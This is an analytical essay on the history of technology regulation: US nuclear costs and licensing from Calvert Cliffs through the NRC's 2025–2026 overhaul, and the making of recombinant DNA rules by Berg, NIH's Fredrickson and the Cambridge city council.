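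The 30 percent figure covers only the rise in containment costs, not the whole rise in nuclear costs. Direct spending on the containment is only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's cost, and four-fifths of the increase in that spending came after 1987, long after the industry had stopped ordering plants. Assigning each change to a cause also required judgment, and safety was one aim of the new design. The model starts in 1976, so it omits the years when costs first climbed.

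Lovering and colleagues compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built, and found much milder increases in many places than in the United States. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". If so, conditions in the United States would explain why costs rose so much there.

Koomey and colleagues object that the comparison used "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest. In the example above, both plants have an overnight cost of $1 billion at either interest rate. The measure therefore leaves out much of the cost of delay, whoever caused it. Koomey and colleagues add that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern period, and that its figures came from the state utility without an independent audit.

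Another weakness of the comparison before and after Three Mile Island is that it sorts reactors by completion date, which puts troubled projects in the later group, including some that were in trouble before the accident. If two reactors were begun in 1970 and one took seven years and the other twelve, only the slower one would count as a post-accident plant. The comparison's cost multiple of 2.8 therefore probably overstates the effect of the new rules.

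Costs had also risen steeply by then. According to a passage from the 2016 paper, quoted in the online discussion *Three Mile Island (1979) doesn’t lead to decline of U.S. nuclear power*, costs rose by 187 percent across 48 reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. The 25 percent that Nordhaus associates with Calvert Cliffs would explain only a small part of that rise. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs through regulation and delay, but 40 percent of American cancellations came before it.

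### What longer reviews bought

Campaigners lost most of their arguments in licensing hearings. Linda Cohen's 1979 study, which Benson summarises, found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits and upheld only four major ones. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Ohio, later compared campaigners to "gnats flying around the giant's head".

Even objections that failed could be associated with long delays. Cases with objections about accident safety took about eleven months longer than others filed in the same year, and those with objections about environmental statements took about six months longer. Procedural objections made no measurable difference. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the regulators' own uncertainty about safety rather than from legal manoeuvring. If so, campaigners mattered when they raised a question that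 the staff could not answer, as Ford and Kendall did about emergency cooling. Campaigners may also have chosen to oppose the plants with the most serious problems.

Benson asked whether the extra time made the plants safer. Operators must report events such as unplanned shutdowns and failed safety equipment to the NRC, under criteria that have been standard since 1984. He compared monthly counts of these reports for 115 reactors up to 2020, controlling for features such as age, size, the builders' experience and state politics. Reactors whose operating licence review took 1 percent longer had about 0.4 percent fewer reports. At that rate, a reactor whose review took four times as long would have roughly 42 percent fewer.

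This is some evidence against the view that long reviews achieved nothing. Benson says he has not shown cause and effect, and there are other reasons for caution. Most of the events are minor, so they are weak evidence about meltdowns. Utilities sometimes slowed a project because money was short or demand had weakened, which lengthened the review without adding scrutiny. Neither the length of the construction-permit review nor the number of documents that state governments filed was related to later safety.

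The result is even harder to extend to the whole history of licensing. Operating-licence reviews became about four times as long over the period, but Benson found no sign that newer reactors were safer than older ones. Reports from the same reactors fell by 97 percent between 1984 and 2020, so what operators learned after opening seems to have mattered much more than the length of the original review.

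### Three Mile Island and Harold Denton

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the second Three Mile Island reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instrument readings confused the operators. The emergency cooling system came on as designed, but they reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

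Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, then began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. News of this frightened people who had already heard officials contradict each other for days, and thousands left. Governor Richard Thornburgh called a late-night press conference and had Harold Denton speak. Denton, the NRC's chief staff official at the site and President Carter's representative there, said the bubble might become a hazard within days but posed no immediate threat. Walker and Wellock credit Denton with calming the area. The next day the NRC determined that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion.

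Denton's influence was real but brief. The bubble would have been harmless whatever he said, but some 144,000 people left the area over five days, and a clumsier spokesman could have set off a more dangerous exodus. Other officials had communicated so badly that an average substitute might well have done worse than Denton. Nothing in the episode suggests that he changed what the NRC required of reactors afterwards.

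The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It tightened operator training, began studying how small failures could grow into large ones, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Any group of commissioners would probably have done much of this, since the accident had exposed those weaknesses. Congress also pressed the agency to improve emergency planning, and the resulting rule required utilities to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a plant. The rule relied on the cooperation of state and local governments, so governors could obstruct a finished plant by withholding it.

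Two governors refused to take part in emergency planning for nuclear plants. Mario Cuomo of New York did so over Shoreham, on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state. Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts did the same over Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in 1988 by assuming that officials would help in a real emergency whatever they said beforehand, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990. Cuomo therefore did more to stop a reactor than Dukakis, but Shoreham's expected cost had risen sharply long before he intervened. NRRI (1980), a research institute serving state utility regulators, reported that the plant would cost at least five times the first estimate.

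American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, and more than forty reactors received full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980. Both facts weaken the case Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, where they argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet. The accident better explains why the plants licensed after it became so expensive, and perhaps why no utility wanted to start another.

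### Why France kept building

France also had protests against nuclear power, but its government continued with a central programme. Its safety office was part of the Ministry of Industry, and the state utility, Électricité de France, effectively set its own standards, according to Devanney. France did not have a fully independent safety authority until 2006. An American campaigner could go to a licensing board, a federal court, a governor or a state utility commission. Benson cites research comparing the United States with Japan that also attributes the intensity of American nuclear disputes to the number of places where opponents could block a decision. A campaigner as talented as Roisman would have had far fewer ways to challenge a decision in France, which is a reason to credit American institutions with much of what American campaigners achieved.

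However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation. The French state owned the utility, financed construction and ordered reactors in standard series, any of which could have kept costs down. Although France avoided the American collapse in orders, its costs still rose with each new series, as the Breakthrough Institute acknowledges. Koomey and colleagues also argue that the full cost of French construction, including interest, was €106 billion rather than the €73 billion given in the official audit.

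Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially those that were half-built when the rules changed. But the rush of orders would probably have ended even without it, because demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. Individual campaigners played an even smaller part, since the Calvert Cliffs suit did not depend on one lawyer and the AEC's staff were already asking for more safety equipment in 1967.

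Japan, which Devanney also admires, built some 60 reactors, taking less than four years each on average. Its nuclear regulator was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply and was still in charge in 2011, when the Fukushima accident led Japan to shut down its other reactors.

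## The remaking of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025 and 2026

The United States separated nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 1975, under a law that is still in force. Between January 2025 and November 2026, President Trump, a few officials from the Department of Energy (DOE) and a new chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the agency's rules, staff and relationship with the White House without a new statute. Congress had already told the NRC to move faster, so some of the change would have come anyway.

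### What Congress had already asked for

Outsiders had pushed the NRC into reform before. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) recounts that Senator Pete Domenici threatened in 1998 to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. By 2000, after trials at eight reactors, the NRC had a new inspection system that graded problems by their importance to safety. The system was praised by the industry and by a former nuclear safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that had fought the AEC over emergency cooling. The NRC's chair had told Domenici that the work was already under way, so he may only have sped it up.

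Developers of smaller, unconventional reactors complained instead about having to follow rules the NRC had written for large water-cooled plants. A witness told the Senate in 2016 that these rules fitted the new designs about as well as catalytic converter standards would fit an electric car. A law enacted in early 2019 required the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor. The NRC issued the resulting rule, known as Part 53, on 30 March 2026.

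President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 after it passed with overwhelming support from both parties. It lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors, made it easier for the NRC to hire, and required a new mission statement committing the agency to "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Commissioners David Wright, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, worked on the wording together, and the NRC adopted it on 24 January 2025. The agency's stated purpose is now to protect the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology.

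### The order of May 2025 and the dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". The order gave the agency eighteen months to review and rewrite its regulations. It also required the NRC to loosen its inspections, cut staff outside reactor licensing, create a fast route for designs that DOE or the military had tested, and reconsider its assumptions about low doses of radiation.

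The order also required deadlines for licensing decisions. *Navigating Nuclear* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the hearing rules that followed, which usually set a schedule of eighteen months for a new reactor and twelve for simpler applications such as licence renewals. Caps on fees enforce the deadlines. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so it can lose income if a review runs over. But a reactor is not approved automatically if the decision is late. This default is milder than the one Frances Kelsey faced in 1960, when a drug could go on sale if she missed her sixty-day deadline.

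In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. According to ProPublica, Trump's team explained that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Commissioner Annie Caputo resigned the following month, saying she wanted to focus on her family. Axios (2025) spoke to nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials, who worried that the public would lose confidence in a regulator that seemed to put politics ahead of safety expertise.

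### The officials who carried out the changes

Much of the public information about the people involved comes from a March 2026 ProPublica investigation. Its central figure is Seth Cohen, a 31-year-old lawyer with no significant experience in nuclear law or policy. He had entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. In the summer of 2025, Cohen led a meeting on reactor licensing at Idaho National Laboratory. He told the officials to expect the NRC to do "whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records of the meeting. That November he became DOE's chief counsel for nuclear policy.

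Cohen pushed to raise the limits on the radiation that plants may emit, and he rejected the idea of making start-ups pay into a fund for workplace accidents. He also handed out Valar Atomics hats at the NRC's offices. Valar wants to build reactors, and NRC ethics officials warned him that handing out the hats probably broke conflict-of-interest rules. He did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

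Two other DOGE recruits came to the NRC with him: Adam Blake, an investor who had founded an AI medical company, and Ankur Bansal, the president of a company that made software for estate agents. David Taggart, an oil and gas lawyer who had worked on DOGE's cuts at DOE, replaced the NRC's top lawyer. Mike King, a career NRC official, replaced Mirela Gavrilas as executive director for operations. Someone familiar with her departure told ProPublica that she retired after others had shut her out of decisions.

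Cohen, Taggart and King sit on a steering committee that oversees the rewrite of the rules. ProPublica also reported that two young lawyers from the president's office, Nicholas Gallagher and Sydney Volanski, had joined the rewrite. The White House denied sending any of its lawyers to work on it.

Investors influenced the choice of officials. At Trump's Florida club, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with money in nuclear companies, helped pick staff for the new administration. Peter Thiel, another nuclear investor, personally vetted at least one candidate for DOE's nuclear office. Leaders of several nuclear companies saw drafts of Trump's orders on nuclear power and could suggest edits.

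At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Senator Sheldon Whitehouse called the steering committee a "covert commission within a commission". Ho Nieh, whom Trump had made NRC chairman in January 2026, replied that it was a temporary project team that coordinated the work but did not write the rules, and that commissioners could reject its recommendations. He confirmed that no commissioner attended its meetings, but he did not say to whom it reported.

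Nieh also defended the White House's review of the NRC's draft rules before publication. A February 2025 order had extended such reviews to independent agencies, including the NRC. He said most of the comments so far concerned the NRC's explanation of why a rule was needed and its estimates of costs and benefits, and that the technical content was largely unchanged. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the NRC has stopped publishing how each commissioner votes on these rules. Nieh promised to give the committee a list.

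### More than 500 departures

ProPublica counted 443 people who left the NRC and 57 who joined between January 2025 and 13 February 2026. In the last year of the Biden administration, the agency had hired nearly 350 people. Crowell told the Senate that by May 2026 the agency had lost 510 employees and added 59. Senator Angela Alsobrooks put expected attrition for the fiscal year at 14 to 15 percent, compared with a historical average of about 8 percent.

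Trump's appointees did not cause all of these departures. Nieh said people had left for better pay in the private sector, shorter commutes and more remote work. Whitehouse, though critical of the administration, agreed that a reviving nuclear industry was competing for the NRC's experts. But one NRC lawyer decided to resign after briefing some of the new arrivals, who the lawyer thought cared little about the rules. Larry Criscione, an examiner with sixteen years at the agency, told Sludge (2026) that staff cuts had left his division severely short of people. Sludge reported that he was forced into early retirement over a LinkedIn post that criticised management.

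The drop in hiring is harder to blame on long commutes. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the NRC also planned to keep shrinking, with a 2027 budget request about 8 percent below the 2026 level. Nieh responded that the agency could do "less with less". He recalled managers telling reviewers to stop spending time on a ventilation system that had no bearing on a reactor's safety. Crowell thought the faster reviews were possible because the NRC was handling applications more or less one at a time. He expected trouble when several different designs arrived together, which had not yet happened.

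### Removal protection and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Before 2025, a president who disagreed with the NRC usually had to wait for commissioners' terms to end to replace them. The commission has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The 1974 law allows a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a limit known as removal protection.

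Suppose a new president inherits a commission with three opponents and two allies. If commissioners are protected from removal, the president gets a majority only when an opponent leaves and the Senate confirms a replacement, which could take years. Without that protection, the president can dismiss two opponents on the first day and leave their seats empty. The three remaining members are enough for a quorum, and the two allies can outvote the remaining opponent.

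The test case came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection. Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025 without claiming any of the grounds the law allowed, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the legal limits on firing FTC commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who cannot answer for officials he cannot dismiss. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions.

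The case concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The report lists writing binding rules and deciding cases among the powers the Court treats as executive. The NRC has both powers, so its commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection from removal without cause. The same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld that protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, an exception unlikely to help the NRC. The Court did not settle whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency's leaders appoint.

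In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted "chaos" as courts and agencies worked out what the decision covered. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has some ways to respond. For example, it could require more than a simple majority for certain decisions, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other party.

Trump had dismissed Hanson a year before the ruling, and the dismissal affected the remaining commissioners well before the Court acted. Crowell told a public Senate hearing in May 2026 that they now had to think twice about what they said "for fear of being fired", and that staff noticed. The threat had evidently not silenced him or his fellow Democrat, Matthew Marzano. Crowell warned at the same hearing that the order's short deadlines could defeat its purpose, and Marzano repeated his legal objection to a plan for plant operators to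 run their own mock-attack exercises.

### Routes around the commission

A company can also build a reactor without an NRC licence if DOE or the military authorises it. Trump's orders created a DOE programme for experimental reactors, which about a dozen companies planned to join. DOE rewrote the safety rules for these reactors and showed them to the companies before the public saw them, as ProPublica noted, citing NPR. By May 2026 DOE had approved three reactors to begin operating, and the target date for the first sustained chain reactions was 4 July. The Army's own programme, Janus, awarded up to $2.2 billion in August to five suppliers of small reactors for military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

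Valar and two other companies tried a third route, suing the NRC to have a state-level regulator oversee their reactors instead. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement, and talks were still under way when ProPublica published its investigation. This may be the clearest sign of what a few appointees can do, because they were willing to negotiate over authority that the NRC would probably have kept by defending the case.

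Companies that want to sell electricity from an ordinary site still generally need NRC approval. In the autumn of 2026 the agency finalised a rule that lets them reuse safety analyses and test data from DOE and military projects. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* presents this as an additional way to show that a design is safe. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that Valar and the Heritage Foundation supported the rule, while sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department. After reading the comments, the NRC added a statement that applicants must still meet all its existing requirements.

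Reusing a good fuel test saves time without reducing safety. But NRC reviewers, with fewer experienced colleagues and a deadline to meet, may accept DOE's judgement along with its data. All five commissioners told the Senate that they would re-examine any issue DOE had not investigated properly.

### Electricity for AI

The administration was open about wanting nuclear power for AI. Trump said he aimed to quadruple nuclear output and supply the data centres behind the AI boom. Cohen told an American Nuclear Society audience that losing the "AI war" would be like the Nazis getting the atomic bomb before the United States. At the start of his Senate testimony, Nieh named AI and data centres among the reasons America urgently needed more energy.

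In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that this demand is putting unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. They estimate that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, citing Anthropic's recommendations to the White House and press coverage of OpenAI's plans. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf fear that regulators will lower their standards to meet an impossible schedule. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their power.

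Their figures also give reason to doubt that faster licensing could do much for AI companies by 2028, since construction alone would take most of that time. AI explains the administration's hurry better than the direction of reform, because Congress had required the new licensing route in early 2019, well before the surge in data centres' demand for electricity.

### The dispute over speed and independence

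Reformers have a good case that the old NRC wasted effort. Longstreth and colleagues, writing for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a non-profit that promotes new energy technology, cite a 1994 study that found inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In the same study, 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing the NRC's requests. Several utilities commissioned that study, but the agency's own inspector general found in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the more important safety issues.

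The same reformers are wary of Trump's approach. They want to end mandatory hearings on uncontested applications and narrow the work of the NRC's outside safety experts, but also want enough staff in key offices and earlier consultation on new rules. They warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency down, and recommend "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change".

In 2026, TerraPower, a developer of advanced reactors, received the first commercial construction permit in nearly a decade. The permit took less than eighteen months and came nine months early. But the company's chief executive, whom Whitehouse quoted at the hearing, said the NRC had started improving four or five years earlier, so licensing would probably have sped up without Cohen or the 2025 order, though perhaps by less.

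Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, told ProPublica that the agency was "no longer an independent regulator". Some supporters of nuclear power have similar worries. Scott Morris, a former senior NRC official who voted for Trump twice and broadly favours deregulation, thought political appointees could now significantly influence safety decisions. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster approvals, said she would like the administration to restore more of the agency's independence.

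However, the NRC has not done everything Cohen wanted. DOE had considered a fivefold increase in the public radiation limit, and internal documents seen by ProPublica suggested that the NRC would probably adopt the relaxed standards. But the NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the general limit, though it would let operators apply for exceptions. The appointees seem to have had more influence over the agency's staffing, legal strategy and pace of work than over this limit.

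### What had become final by late 2026

The order's eighteen months ended on 23 November 2026 with the rewrite incomplete. Undoing the changes would be easy in some cases and slow in others:

| Change | Status in late November 2026 | What undoing it would require |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of draft rules | In force | A new executive order |
| Shorter inspections | Commissioners approved them in early 2026 | A new vote, and enough inspectors |
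| Faster hearings on disputed licences | Final, for cases announced from 3 December | A new rulemaking |
| Reuse of DOE and military test data | Final | A new rulemaking |
| Smaller role for outside safety experts | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless serious objections arrive | A new rulemaking |
| Radiation rules and the main overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed | Withdrawal, if they are not final by then |
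| Licences and permits already issued | In force | Legal grounds for revoking each one |

The hearing rule would have hindered campaigners like Daniel Ford, the young economist who questioned the AEC's witnesses in 1972. The NRC first proposed to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits of an objection before the agency decided whether to hear it, but it dropped both ideas after public comment. It still ended the requirement for its staff to provide a hearing file, and documents from inside the AEC had been vital to Ford's side.

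The outside experts belong to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has advised on reactor safety since before the NRC existed. In 1956 it said there was too little information to conclude that a new type of reactor near Detroit could run safely. The AEC approved construction anyway, and part of the core later melted, though no radiation escaped. Under the new rule, the committee would still review novel designs like that one, but it would no longer examine routine licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports annual savings of less than $400,000. The House has passed a bill that would write the order's limits on the committee into law. If the Senate passes it too, a later administration would need Congress to reverse those limits.

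The largest changes had made less progress. The NRC proposed a major revision of its licensing rules on 1 July, and Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described an overhaul of licensing and oversight that was still a proposal in September. By May the agency had also renewed the licences of fifteen operating reactors and licensed a factory for advanced reactor fuel. A new president could not easily revoke those licences, and would have little reason to if the plants ran safely.

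*Trump v. Slaughter* makes the other changes easier to reverse, because the next president can dismiss Nieh and his colleagues as readily as Trump dismissed Hanson. Replacing the departed staff would take much longer. Recruits to the NRC's training programme spend about eighteen months on courses and at power plants, and Commissioner Douglas Weaver told the Senate that even then they are not fully qualified.

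## Recombinant DNA: scientists, a mayor and a litigant

Unlike the NRC's powers, the main American rules for splicing genes were never based on an act of Congress. Congress considered about a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. The people who shaped the rules had to use other means, including an appeal to colleagues, control of research grants, a city ordinance and a lawsuit under an environmental law.

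Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from different organisms. By the early 1970s they had enzymes that cut DNA at specific points and left "sticky" ends, which would join to other pieces cut the same way. A researcher could splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copied the frog gene each time they divided. Much of the worry came from the use of *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a laboratory strain escaped carrying a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a tumour virus, that DNA might spread to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

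### Paul Berg and the voluntary pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was one of the first to make recombinant DNA. Before he published his method, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory warned him that tumour genes from the virus he was using might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many people by then working with viruses were biochemists who thought of them as chemical reagents and had not learned a microbiologist's precautions.

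In the summer of 1973, after other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks. The academy's president asked Berg for advice, and Berg gathered a small group at MIT the following April. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July.

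The letter's eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in splicing other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that their worry was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would mean losing some worthwhile research. They had no power to enforce it, yet the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone complied. It probably helped that several signatories were leaders in the field and were giving up experiments they could have done themselves.

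In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind barriers. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk:

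| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| **Low** | Putting DNA from a frog or another cold-blooded animal into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, the safest available bacteria |
| **Moderate** | Putting DNA from a monkey or another warm-blooded animal into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that multiply poorly elsewhere |
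| **High** | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scientists put off some experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They expected to relax the precautions as they learned more.

The organisers had called the meeting to review the science and discuss biohazards, and their statement covers only those subjects. It omits biological weapons, the alteration of human genes and the public's part in deciding what research should go ahead. It warns that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later, but sets no rules for deliberately releasing altered organisms.

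Berg was probably replaceable as the academy's adviser, since the vote in New Hampshire came before anyone asked him for advice. The pause was a less obvious step than another committee, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that the others at the MIT meeting agreed to it promptly. A British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, so Britain would probably have had some rules even without the conference, though perhaps not without the letter.

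### Donald Fredrickson and the research grant

The 1974 letter had also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October, and the committee spent most of 1975 turning Asilomar's broad advice into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that when he took the job he had barely heard of the enzymes that made the technique possible.

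On 5 December 1975 the committee finally agreed on a text. Its chairman, Hans Stetten, telephoned Fredrickson with the news and returned to his colleagues looking deflated, because Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. The law did not require a hearing. NIH directors had long been able to set conditions for the researchers they funded, and another director could have signed the text without one. Fredrickson held the hearing in February 1976 because he thought only an open discussion would ease the tension and prepare NIH for the criticism to come.

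He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, EK2, researchers had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

A laboratory that ignored the guidelines broke no law, but it could lose its NIH money, which was a serious threat to most university biologists. NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. At its urging, President Ford brought in the other federal agencies that funded such work, and they agreed to apply the same rules. Companies that took no federal money were not bound by these rules, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most chose to comply.

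Fredrickson took a legal risk by acting in June. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling, called for an environmental study first, and NIH did not finish its study until October 1977. He went ahead because scientists were losing patience with the voluntary agreements and some communities were threatening to write their own rules or ban the research. Waiting would have left the country without national rules for another sixteen months. Two lawsuits followed in 1977. Friends of the Earth filed one to stop all recombinant research. In the other, a judge ruled in March 1978 that NIH had by then taken "a hard look" at the consequences.

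The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH, which paid for most of the research, should not also regulate it. Critics had said much the same about the AEC. The conflict of interest did less visible harm at NIH, partly because the danger turned out to be much smaller than NIH had assumed in its guidelines.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legally binding regulations partly because NIH could revise them more easily. The first version needed revision within six months, but NIH had not included a procedure for changing it, and it barely changed for two and a half years. Fredrickson also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote it had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely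 to become an epidemic pathogen. The revision then went through two more rounds of hearings, partly because environmental groups and officials in NIH's parent department wanted more procedural safeguards.

The new guidelines took effect in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. That July NIH also exempted studies using the K-12 strain, which were about 80 percent of the total. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative to the voluntary proposal that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. An acting director adopted it, so the system outlasted Fredrickson's time as director.

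Any NIH director would probably have issued guidelines in 1976, since the committee had already written them. Fredrickson's own contribution was to open the process to critics and to publish the guidelines before the environmental study was ready. Opening the process may have slowed the later revision, but it made it harder for opponents to claim that nobody had consulted them.

### Alfred Vellucci and the Cambridge ordinance

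On the day Fredrickson released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard University should build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists had objected to the plan, and a local weekly had published an exposé. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, openly disliked Harvard. He warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein", according to *Cambridge Day*. In a recording published in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were not scientists and did not understand the abbreviations.

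Lev-Ari's *The late Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci welcomed Life Sciences Labs to Cambridge* (2016) reports that Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, limited to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), local critics of the research complained that this did not affect work already under way at Harvard and MIT.

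The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. Sullivan (1976) wrote to the council that he had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the scientists were divided and few of those who understood the subject had an open mind. He instead chose nine residents, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for their laboratory plans.

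The members heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, praised their work.

Vellucci made a last attempt to ban the research completely. When it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations on 7 February 1977, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Councillor Barbara Ackerman had argued that a ban would only drive scientists into "their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

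The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned the NIH guidelines into law for everyone in the city, including companies with no federal grant. It required safety training, a community representative on each institution's safety committee, and efforts to check whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. If NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

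Vellucci did more to bring the subject to public attention than to decide the outcome. The objections at Harvard and the newspaper story might have led to a hearing under another mayor, and San Diego, Ann Arbor and New York also held hearings. The moratorium needed all five of its votes but stopped no work then in progress. The ordinance had more effect, and it owed a good deal to Sullivan's decision to appoint laypeople. It also gave the research a secure legal footing, which was nearly the opposite of what Vellucci wanted.

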